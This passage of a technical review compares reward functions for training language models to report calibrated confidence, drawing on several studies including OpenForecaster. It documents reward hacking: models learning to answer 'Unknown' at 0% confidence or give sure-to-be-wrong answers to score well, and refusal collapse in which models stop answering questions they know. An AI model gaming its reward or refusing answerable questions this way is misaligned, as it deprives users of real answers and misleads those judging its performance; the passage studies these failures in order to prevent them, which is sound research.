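| 0.5c − (q − c)² | w = 0.5 | (no name) | (no name) | Brier-2, after doubling |
| c − (q − c)² | w = 1 | RLCR | Only Brier score | Brier-1 |
| 2c − (q − c)² | w = 2 | (no name) | Accuracy + Brier score | Brier-½, after halving |

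The names can mislead readers comparing results. Training on the "Brier score" alone sharply reduced accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments but improved it in Chandak and colleagues', because Tan's reward has w = 0 and Chandak's has w = 1.

### Why the Brier penalty works and the logarithmic one does not

Damani and colleagues considered whether a model trained on a combined reward would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong in order to keep its calibration loss small. They proved that this is not the best strategy when w = 1. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals that answer's probability of being right. Among answers reported with their true probabilities, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Both results follow from the formula above, since V(p) is p² when w = 1.

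The second part assumes that the model reports its confidence honestly, which it doesn't yet do early in training. Even without that assumption, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one at any fixed confidence q, so an overconfident model also gains by improving its answers.

The theorem extends to other proper scoring rules if their penalties are bounded. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for a right answer given at confidence q and S(q, 0) the penalty for a wrong one. With the reward w·c − S(q, c), being right at confidence q pays better than being wrong if

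w > S(q, 1) − S(q, 0).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. This is less than 1 whenever the confidence q is above zero, so a weight of 1 is enough in all those cases.

For the logarithmic score, the required weight is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as the confidence q approaches zero. It is 4.6 at a confidence of 1%, 6.9 at 0.1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. So for any finite weight the designer picks, a right answer earns less than a wrong one when the confidence is low enough.

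Suppose a model's best answer has a 1% chance of being right and the model reports exactly that. With w = 1 and the logarithmic penalty, its expected reward is −0.046. Giving up is better, because an impossible answer reported at 0% gets a reward of zero. Raising w to 5 brings the expected reward of the best answer up to −0.006, which is still below zero. Giving up is better whenever the chance of success is below about 65% at w = 1, or about 2% at w = 5. Raising w lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

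A designer can still use the logarithmic score by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues used a minimum of 1/202 and a weight equivalent to w = 5.3, so a right answer earned more than a wrong one at every confidence the model could express.

### General conditions

Tan and colleagues generalise the theorem to rewards in which the credit for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They define "confidence reward hacking" as answering wrongly, or abstaining, to get a better calibration score. They call a reward non-hackable if an honest report is the best report and V(p) never falls as p rises.

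They prove that a smooth reward meets this definition exactly when three conditions hold. The first is that

p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0

for every p, so that at the honest report, the expected gain from slightly more confidence cancels the expected loss. The second is that f never falls and g never rises as confidence goes up. The third is that f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence.

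The third condition is the one that prevents hacking. An honest model earns V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Differentiating this gives f(p) − g(p) plus the expression that the first condition sets to zero, so

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

An answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward as long as, at the same confidence, a right answer earns more than a wrong one. The reward for a right answer, f, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one, g, falls, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence, and a designer only has to check it there. For the rewards in this family, the gap at q = 0 is w − 1, so the smallest safe weight is again w = 1.

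Tan and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the definition from a strict one. The accuracy-only reward meets only the weak version because it is not strictly proper.

Another, more intuitive way to build these rewards starts from Kalai and colleagues' exam scoring, where a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when p exceeds t. In a set of such exams with thresholds from 0 to 1, stating a confidence of 70% amounts to answering in every exam with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest. The reward is the weighted total of the scores from all the exams.

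If the exam with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

This is the free-form Brier reward. Giving every exam the same weight instead produces a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It penalizes confident errors without limit, but it is non-hackable because the logarithmic score's problem occurs at low confidence, where the hybrid behaves like half the Brier reward.

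They prove that every non-hackable reward has this form, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger than the first, for wrong answers. In the Brier family, the first constant exceeds the second by w − 1, so a weight of 2 is equivalent to the free-form Brier reward plus one extra point for each right answer.

A designer may want the model to abstain when its answer is very unlikely to be right, for example to avoid spreading falsehoods. The designer can use V(p) to set the weight. If abstentions count as wrong answers, then with w = 0.8, answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 20%. Tan and colleagues offer a more general construction, but the threshold in their theorem is the point where V(p) stops falling. In the Brier case, answering beats abstaining only above twice that value.

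### What happened under hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues tested the theory on three small models: Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B Instruct. They used variants of GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation and sampled eight responses per question. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100.

The training data came from HotpotQA and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. A modified version of HotpotQA, based on the design of Damani and colleagues, leaves out key paragraphs, which makes some questions much harder than others. This set therefore shows most clearly where a reward discourages answering.

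The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on the modified set. Log-1 is the logarithmic penalty with w = 1.

| Reward | Accuracy, both paragraphs | One paragraph | Neither | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Brier-1 (w = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Brier-2 (w = 0.5) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.97 |
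| Pure Brier (w = 0) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0001 | not reported |

The model trained with the pure Brier reward answered almost nothing correctly. Its ECE was 0.005, which comes only from rounding in the confidence scale, where a written "0" counts as about 0.5%. By the end of such runs, the models could give responses like "Unknown" with confidence 0.

Brier-2 reduced accuracy more selectively. Relative to accuracy-only training, it cut accuracy by about a sixth on questions with both paragraphs and by more than half on questions with neither. This fits the theory, in which giving up raises the expected reward only when p is below 50%.

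Brier score and AUROC, the usual calibration measures, would not have revealed the problem. Both improved as accuracy fell, because an answer that is sure to be wrong, given at 0% confidence, has almost no Brier loss and is easy to rank below a serious attempt. The problem does show up in accuracy minus Brier score, which is the average free-form Brier reward. This difference was 0.21 for Brier-1, 0.17 for Brier-2, 0.05 for Log-1 and zero for the pure Brier reward.

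Two other language models also judged whether each of Qwen3-4B's responses was an abstention. According to one judge, the model abstained on 13% of the modified HotpotQA questions before training. That share fell to 3% after accuracy-only training, stayed at 13% after Brier-1, and rose to 29% after Brier-2 and 94% after the pure Brier reward. The other judge found somewhat more abstentions but ranked the rewards in the same order.

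Brier-2 did not always cause harm, as the overall accuracies show.

| Model and dataset | Before reinforcement learning | Accuracy-only | Brier-1 (w = 1) | Brier-2 (w = 0.5) | Pure Brier (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | 25.0% | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 43.6% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, modified HotpotQA | 27.9% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
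| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath | 16.3% | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, modified HotpotQA | 31.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath | 32.7% | 45.3% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, modified HotpotQA | 30.1% | 39.8% | 41.9% | 29.8% | 0.0% |

With Qwen2.5-3B, Brier-2 did no visible harm on BigMath but wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, even though the incentive to give up was present in both cases. On the hardest third of BigMath, the accuracy-only model got 32% right, well below the 50% threshold, yet the model trained with Brier-2 was just as accurate there.

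The difference may arise because the model began with fewer right answers on DeepMath, so an early "Unknown" would more often have been the best response in its group. Another possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce giving up only if the model sometimes does it, and a mathematics problem prompts this less than a question whose key paragraphs are missing. Tan and colleagues tested neither explanation and leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

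The size of the threshold doesn't reliably predict the damage either. Log-1 makes giving up worthwhile below 65%, so it should do more harm than Brier-2. It did for both Qwen models on modified HotpotQA, but Gemma reached 42.0% accuracy with Log-1 and only 29.8% with Brier-2.

On DeepMath, Qwen3-4B often failed to produce output in the required format, which affected both accuracy and calibration. The rise from 45.3% to 70.5% is therefore poor evidence that a Brier penalty makes a model better at mathematics.

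These experiments still show more than the earlier work did. Damani and colleagues had also tried hackable rewards but, according to Tan and colleagues, found no concrete evidence of hacking when they trained for correctness and calibration together. Whether a weight below 1 ruins training may depend on the dataset.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

All non-hackable rewards are highest in expectation when the model reports its confidence honestly, but they differ in how they penalise small errors. Under the Brier reward, stating a confidence 20 points too high lowers the expected reward exactly as much as stating one 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues constructed other rewards that penalise one of these errors less than the other, and arranged them on a spectrum. Under these rewards, a model that can't estimate p precisely should drift towards the error with the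 smaller penalty.

The Overconfidence-k rewards penalize overstated confidence less, and approach the accuracy-only reward as k grows. The Underconfidence-k rewards penalize understated confidence less, and approach the Brier-log hybrid as k grows. Both approach Brier-1 as k goes to zero.

The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the formulas, assuming an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The last two show how many percentage points Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence was above its accuracy after training.

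| Reward | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% | Overconfidence, BigMath | Overconfidence, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 | 54.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | −4.2 | 5.7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

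Overconfidence tends to fall from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly in the first two steps. After that the order is unreliable. Overconfidence-4 was better calibrated than Brier-1 on modified HotpotQA, and the hybrid was less underconfident than Underconfidence-4 on BigMath. On ordinary HotpotQA, every reward from Overconfidence-4 downward still left the model overconfident by 11 to 13 points. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

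Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. With Brier-1 on BigMath, the model was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of problems and overconfident by 19 points on the hardest third. It had learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.53 for accuracy-only training, but its confidence didn't vary enough between them.

Accuracy differed little between most of these rewards. For Qwen2.5-3B, it stayed within about two percentage points of accuracy-only training on BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA. On DeepMath, most of the non-hackable rewards gave between 39% and 43%, but the hybrid gave only 26%. By definition, a non-hackable reward is higher for a better answer, but the definition doesn't set how much higher. For unlikely answers, the extra reward under the hybrid is only about half that under Brier-1. These results give little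 practical reason to prefer a more complicated reward to Brier-1.

### What limits the weight from above

In theory, w has no upper limit. Even at w = 100, a model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its honest confidence in that answer. The limit comes from training, where raising w makes the calibration signal weaker relative to the correctness signal.

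Stating confidence q when the probability of being right is p lowers the expected reward by (q − p)², whatever the weight w. A right answer scores w − 1 + 2q more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time and it states 50%. The exaggeration lowers its average reward by 0.04, while a right answer scores 1, 2 or 10 points more than a wrong one at weights of 1, 2 and 10. From one response to the next, whether the answer happens to be right therefore affects the reward far more than the exaggeration does.

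The training algorithm has to average over many responses to detect the small penalty through this noise. In this example, distinguishing an honest 30% from an exaggerated 50% takes about five times as many responses at w = 2 as at w = 1, and about 140 times as many at w = 10. The problem arises only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all the responses in a group name the same candidate, they get the same credit, which cancels out when their advantages are computed.

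Larger rewards also produce larger updates, which the usual training software scales down. For example, Tan and colleagues capped the size of each update and used an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. When the correctness signal dominates, this scaling shrinks the calibration signal along with it. Their Brier-k notation shows the effect by fixing the reward for a right answer given with certainty at 1, which makes the penalty for misreporting (q − p)²/w. The penalty for overstating a probability by 20 points is 0.04 at w = 1, 0.02 at w = 2 and 0.004 at w = 10.

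Overconfidence-1000 gives some indication of what a weak penalty does. In the table above, its penalty for overstating confidence by 20 points is 0.005, about the same as with a weight of 7 or 8 on that scale. After 500 training steps, the model trained with it was overconfident by 18 points on BigMath, 23 on modified HotpotQA, and 33 on ordinary HotpotQA. The last figure is the same as for accuracy-only training. The comparison is rough because this reward has a different shape from the Brier family's, but it suggests that a strictly proper reward can leave much of the overconfidence in place if the penalty is small.

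Direct comparisons of weights cover a narrow range. Tan and colleagues trained with w = 0, 0.5 and 1, while Chandak and colleagues trained with w = 1 and 2, and both included the accuracy-only reward. On a validation set of 207 forecasting questions, w = 2 gave higher accuracy than w = 1 with about the same calibration-sensitive score. Neither study tried a finite weight above 2, so a designer who wants to go higher should compare several values on held-out questions, measuring ECE as well as accuracy.

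## Why a Brier-based reward can discourage attempts at hard questions

A weight (w) of 1 is just large enough that a more likely answer always has a higher expected reward. On hard questions, however, the difference in expected reward is so small that a model may learn little from it. Chandak and colleagues encountered this problem while developing OpenForecaster. A version trained with w = 1 answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for a version trained with w = 2.

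### Long shots earn almost nothing

With w = 1, a model that reports its true probability earns V(p) = p² on average, a curve that is nearly flat close to zero. Suppose better reasoning raises the chance of naming the right person from 5% to 10%. The model's accuracy doubles, but its expected reward rises by only 0.0075, from 0.0025 to 0.01. On an easier question, going from 85% to 90% would raise the expected reward by 0.0875, more than ten times as much.

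With w = 2, V(p) is p + p². Raising p from 5% to 10% now increases V by 0.0575, and raising it from 85% to 90% increases V by 0.1375. The gain is still larger on easy questions, but only by a factor of about 2.4.

Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero whether w is 1 or 2. At w = 1, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, gets only 0.0025 more on average. A model that answered "Unknown" to a hundred such questions would miss about five right answers but lose only 0.25 in total reward, a quarter of what it gets for one right answer given with 100% confidence. At w = 2, it would lose 5.25.

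A correct guess at 5% confidence earns a reward of 0.0975 when w = 1 and 1.0975 when w = 2, while a wrong guess earns −0.0025 in both cases. So when w = 1, the rare correct guess that the model could learn from earns a reward not much above zero.

### Overconfidence makes giving up pay at first

These figures assume honest confidence, which models seldom have at the start of training. For any stated confidence q, the expected reward at w = 1 is

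E[R] = 2pq − q² = q(2p − q).

The expected reward is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, earns 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.24 on average.

The model can avoid this loss in two ways. It can write "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which raises the reward to zero, a gain of 0.24. Or it can keep the guess and lower its confidence to 10%, which raises the reward to 0.01, a gain of 0.25. The second gain is only 0.01 larger, so early in training the reward encourages both almost equally.

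| Chance of being right | Honest guess, w = 1 | Honest guess, w = 2 | Guess stated at 60%, w = 1 | Guess stated at 60%, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.30 |

With a weight of 2, an overconfident guess that has a 10% chance of being correct still earns less than "Unknown", so an overconfident model still has an incentive to abstain. But a guess that honestly reports 10% confidence earns 0.11 more than "Unknown" instead of 0.01 more, which gives a model that has stopped attempting hard questions a much stronger incentive to try them again.

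Chandak and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which before training got 19.3% of their validation questions right and averaged −0.009 on the w = 1 reward. It would have scored slightly better by answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence every time.

### Turning news into training questions

Chandak and colleagues built their training questions from about 248,000 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions per article, each with some background, a rule for settling it, a date and a short answer. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked the questions and chose the best one from each article.

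| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| After checking that the article settles the answer | 295,274 |
| After choosing the best question per article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| After keeping only events from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the chosen questions leaked the answer in their own text, despite instructions to avoid this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected most of them, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest.

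Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. It improved after training on 30,000 questions without leaks. It reached the highest accuracy and best score of the three runs after training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions.

To check the final set, the researchers gave the larger Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. The dates are less reliable because newspapers sometimes report an event late, so a question may ask the model to predict something that earlier articles had already reported. The researchers corrected this carefully in the test set but only roughly in the training data, to save money.

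*Forbes* supplied 44% of the articles, and about 65% of the answers are names of people or places. A model can rarely guess such names correctly, so for many of the questions p is near zero, where p² is nearly flat.

*Curating the Future*, the version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, emphasizes this filtering more. Its abstract describes the same dataset and model and again credits an improved reward, but it adds no figures comparing the rewards.

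### News retrieval and the training run

OpenForecaster reads recent news before it answers. Chandak and colleagues took the news from a dated archive of about a million articles rather than a live search engine, which could have revealed the outcome through updated pages or the ranking of its results. They used only articles published at least a month before the event. They split the articles into passages of 512 tokens and used an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, to find the five most relevant to each question. Retrieval raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models they tried, and adding more than five passages brought little further gain. In training, they varied the number of passages from zero to five so that the forecaster could also work with little news.

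The final GRPO run scored responses to open-ended questions with the accuracy-plus-Brier reward, using w = 2. A response lost one point if the program could not extract both an answer and a probability from it. "Unknown" at 0% contains both, so it avoided this penalty and scored zero. Penalizing the word "Unknown" would not have prevented this, since any impossible name at 0% also scores zero.

The researchers also included about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier penalty alone for these, since the correctness weight makes no difference on yes-or-no questions. These questions also have no equivalent of answering "Unknown" at 0%, because 0% is a confident forecast that the event won't happen, and the model loses a full point if it does.

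The researchers trained on both kinds of question because neither could replace the other. In smaller runs, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions hardly improved the average w = 1 reward on open-ended questions, which went from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised that reward to 0.086 and increased accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%, but didn't help on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. An even mixture raised the reward to 0.065 and also improved the Metaculus results. In the final run, the yes-or-no questions came last, in separate batches, which the researchers found crucial for good performance on them.

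### Results on later events

For the test, Chandak and colleagues wrote questions about events from May to August 2025, using five news outlets that had supplied no training articles. They removed questions that another model could not answer even with a search engine, corrected the dates, and checked the rest by hand. This left 302 questions.

OpenForecaster answered 33% of the questions correctly. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size, though somewhat less accurate than several other large models. On Brier score, defined here as the average w = 1 reward, it beat even OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All the models tended to do worse on events further in the future. The training also helped models from other families, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

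On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark, OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy of the models tested. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, including the factual questions of SimpleQA and the academic questions of GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest using this calibration to reduce false statements by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". Because this abstention happens after training, it cannot affect what the model learns.

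Logical consistency improved less than the paper's main text reports. Chandak and colleagues tested ten rules that a set of probabilities should obey, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. They measured violations in two ways, one based on the profit a bettor could make from them and the other on a statistical test. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, but the detailed table gives 15% and 4%, and its individual entries average to the smaller figures. The trained model did worse on the rule about opposites, with violations up 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

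Another experiment first trained the model to imitate 10,000 reasoning traces from Grok-3-mini, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster and almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score was slightly lower. By the decomposition of the Brier score, its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones less well than OpenForecaster's did.

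These tests compare OpenForecaster with its untrained version and with other models. They show that the whole recipe works, but not how much of the improvement comes from choosing w = 2 over w = 1.

### How individual forecasts changed

One validation question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange-visitor programme. The answer was Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, but the retrieved articles described a 72-hour deadline set by Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security.

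| Point in training | Answer | Confidence | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Kristi Noem | 95% | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Checkpoint 400 | Kristi Noem | 70% | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Checkpoint 800 | Marco Rubio | 70% | 0.91 | 1.91 |

The model first lowered its confidence in the wrong name, then gave the right one, after its reasoning mentioned the reference to the Secretary of State in the question's background. That reasoning still wrongly placed Rubio in the office in 2024. A reward that depends only on the outcome would reinforce this mistake along with the rest of the response.

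Another forecast that got worse was about which Australian state, besides New South Wales, a second surge of rain and wind would affect. The untrained model and checkpoint 400 both correctly answered Victoria, the latter with 60% confidence. Checkpoint 800 answered Queensland, also with 60% confidence. In its reasoning, it considered 40% or 50% before settling on 60% because the articles mentioned Queensland prominently. It also restated the scoring rule, which the researchers explain in their prompts.

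Chandak and colleagues read through the wrong answers on the test set and found three common patterns:

- **The articles lacked the necessary fact.** The model had to say when New York would certify its mayoral primary. It recalled that this takes two to six weeks after the vote on 24 June, but then answered 15 August, at 20%. The right answer was 15 July.
- **The model fell back on general knowledge.** Asked what name the new pope would take, it answered "Pius" at 10%. The new pope became Leo XIV.
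- **The model chose the most prominent candidate.** It expected Chelsea to face Bayern Munich in the Club World Cup, at 40%, when the opponent was Benfica.

The researchers criticize the second pattern because the model guesses instead of admitting that the articles don't settle the question, but the larger weight encourages such guesses. If "Pius" really had a 10% chance, guessing it was the right policy under their reward. A reader who wants a list of possibilities might prefer that guess to "Unknown", though a reader who treats any named answer as a recommendation might not. Whether frequent "Unknown" answers are a fault therefore depends partly on how the answers are used.

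### Three rewards on 207 questions

Chandak and colleagues chose the reward by training Qwen3-8B on the full dataset in three ways and comparing the results on 207 questions drawn from the *Guardian* in July 2025.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average w = 1 reward | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | improved | below zero | not reported |
| w = 1 | improved less | positive | about 40% |
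| w = 2 | higher than with w = 1 | about the same as with w = 1 | about 4% |

The model trained only for accuracy had a worse average Brier score than it would have got by stating 0% confidence every time, because it was too confident in its wrong answers.

The researchers attribute the difference between w = 1 and w = 2 to exploration, the variety of answers a model tries during training. When the model has low confidence, a right answer earns little more than a wrong one, so the model stops guessing and misses chances to find better answers. They introduce this as a hypothesis, writing that the Brier reward alone "might hurt exploration", but elsewhere in the paper they state it as a result.

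A simpler explanation is that the model could still have guessed, but the reward gave it almost no incentive to. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the weak incentive could itself cause the loss of exploration. If exploration did not decline, a model trained with w = 1 has learned as much as the other and only leaves out guesses that are unlikely to be right. If exploration did decline, the model has also missed things it would have learned by trying.

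The weak incentive is enough to explain the reported pattern. Suppose the w = 2 model replaced "Unknown" with an honest guess in 36% of responses, the difference between the two models. If those guesses had a 10% chance of being right, accuracy would rise by 3.6 percentage points and the average w = 1 reward by 0.0036. With a 5% chance, the increases would be 1.8 points and 0.0009. In both cases, accuracy rises noticeably but the reward barely changes, as in the experiment.

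Some loss of exploration is still plausible. If a model makes eight independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, at least one is right about 34% of the time. If it answers "Unknown" in four of the eight responses, that falls to about 19%, and the model has fewer successes to learn from. The comparison doesn't measure this effect separately.

A direct test would require both models to name a real candidate on every question. If the w = 1 model then caught up in accuracy, it had only been withholding guesses, but if it stayed behind, it had probably learned less. Counting the different names in each group of eight responses during training would also help, since more exploration should produce more distinct names.

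The difference in "Unknown" answers is too large to be explained by which 207 questions were chosen, but the difference in accuracy is less certain. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error on 207 questions is about three percentage points, although comparing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The researchers report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between runs. They also used the same small set to make several design decisions, which can favour choices that happen to suit those questions.

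It is also unclear whether w = 1 causes "Unknown" answers or only fails to discourage them. The 40% and 4% figures don't resolve this because both describe trained models. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B abstained as often after training with w = 1 as before it, so the reward seems only to have failed to discourage abstention.

Those experiments also suggest that the problem is limited to very hard questions, since Qwen2.5-3B lost almost no accuracy with w = 1, even on questions it got right only about 20% of the time. At p = 0.2, an honest guess earns 0.04 on average, sixteen times as much as at p = 0.05. Forecasting questions that ask for a name probably include many more with p close to zero.

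The prompts may have contributed too. In the prompts they published, Chandak and colleagues state the Brier rule, give a numerical example and tell the model to maximize its score. A model can infer from this that a wrong answer is penalized least when its stated probability is 0%. With the same reward, a prompt that asked only for an answer and a probability might produce fewer "Unknown" answers.

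### When refusing is a separate action

Some training schemes let the model refuse explicitly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines exam-style scoring, in which a wrong answer loses λ points and a refusal earns zero. An ideal decision-maker would refuse only when its probability of being correct is below λ/(1 + λ), but the paper shows that a model trained by gradient steps can drift into refusing nearly every question, including ones it can answer.

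Let A be the probability that the model answers a question, and let z be the internal score, or logit, that controls it, so that A = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Answering earns m = (1 + λ)p − λ on average and refusing earns zero, so the expected reward is A·m. A small increase in z changes it at the rate

A(1 − A)·m.

If the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model has strength β and the score started at z₀, the total push on z is

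A(1 − A)·[m − β(z − z₀)].

The factor A(1 − A) multiplies both parts. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. At that rate, the reward barely pushes the model towards answering, and the penalty that should pull it back has weakened by the same factor.

A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training it to refuse hard ones can also make it refuse easy ones. This training would do little harm if the model had a separate z for each question. Each z would then settle at z₀ + m/β, so with a small β, the model would answer wherever m is positive.

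For example, if λ is 4.5, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct, p, is above 82%. Answering a question with p = 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.45, while answering one with p = 0.25 gives −3.125. If four fifths of the questions have p = 0.25 and the rest have p = 0.9, answering all of them gives an average of about −2.4. Refusing them all raises the average to zero, so the training curve shows a large improvement even though the model no longer answers any questions.

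Che and colleagues identify three conditions that must all hold for the collapse: answering every question must lose reward on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal that controls the decision to answer, and refusing must be a separate action. Their theory covers simplified models, but they also tested the mechanism on real ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. A fifth were questions the model usually got right, and it got the rest right about 15 to 35% of the time. The first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. They did not use standard-deviation normalisation in these runs.

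On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it still knew the answers to.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

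One run of the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps and refused almost everything for the next 6,000 or so steps. It then recovered to a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so it still refused many questions it could answer. The collapse can be temporary, but few designers would continue such a run long enough to see the recovery.

### Requiring an answer and a confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing the refusal option during training, so the model must answer every question and report a confidence. After training, the user sets a confidence threshold, and the system withholds answers with confidence below it.

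Their Proposition 9 concerns the reward for this scheme:

αc + 1 − (q − c)².

The constant 1 makes no difference, so Che and colleagues' α is the weight w and this is the same family of rewards as before. Like Tan and colleagues, they reject the pure Brier reward because it rewards a model for making its answers to hard questions worse. At w = 1, they note, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one at the same confidence. This difference shrinks to zero as the confidence does, so a model that is never right and always states 0%, such as one that always answers "Unknown", has no incentive to make its answers better or worse. With any w above 1, a right answer earns more than a wrong one even at zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight strictly above 1. Tan and colleagues' definition of a non-hackable reward differs only in also accepting w = 1.

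The live test used w = 2, the same weight as OpenForecaster, on the same mixture of easy and hard questions. "Coverage" is the share of questions on which the model's confidence exceeded the 82% threshold.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, start | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, end | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end (one run) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

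Neither model collapsed, and the smaller one improved on all three measures in each of its three runs. But the experiment did not include w = 1, so the case for a weight strictly above 1 rests on the derivation. The confidence also came from a small linear layer applied to the model's internal state after the question, rather than from text the model wrote. Che and colleagues say that written confidence remains untested in their setting.

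OpenForecaster fills part of that gap, since it does write its confidence. Its required format had no refusal option either, yet the version trained with w = 1 still answered "Unknown" in 40% of responses. Requiring an answer isn't enough if the model can write a meaningless one, so the correctness weight has to make a real attempt earn more reward than an answer like "Unknown".

The formula for refusing may also explain why training could leave so many "Unknown" answers even though honest guessing always earns the most reward. Let A now be the probability that the model names a real candidate. While the model is overconfident, its guesses on hard questions lose reward, so training lowers A. Once its confidence is honest, guesses earn more than "Unknown", but training pushes A back up with a strength of only A(1 − A)·V(p). If A has fallen to 1% and p is 5%, this is about 0.000025 at w = 1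 and 0.0005 at w = 2.

Nobody has tested this account on a forecaster, but it implies that using the larger weight from the beginning, and tracking the share of "Unknown" answers during training, is safer than raising the weight after the model has stopped guessing. In this example, the larger weight makes the push back toward guessing about twenty times stronger, but that push is still weak once the model has nearly stopped guessing.

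## Setting up GRPO so that it does not distort the probabilities

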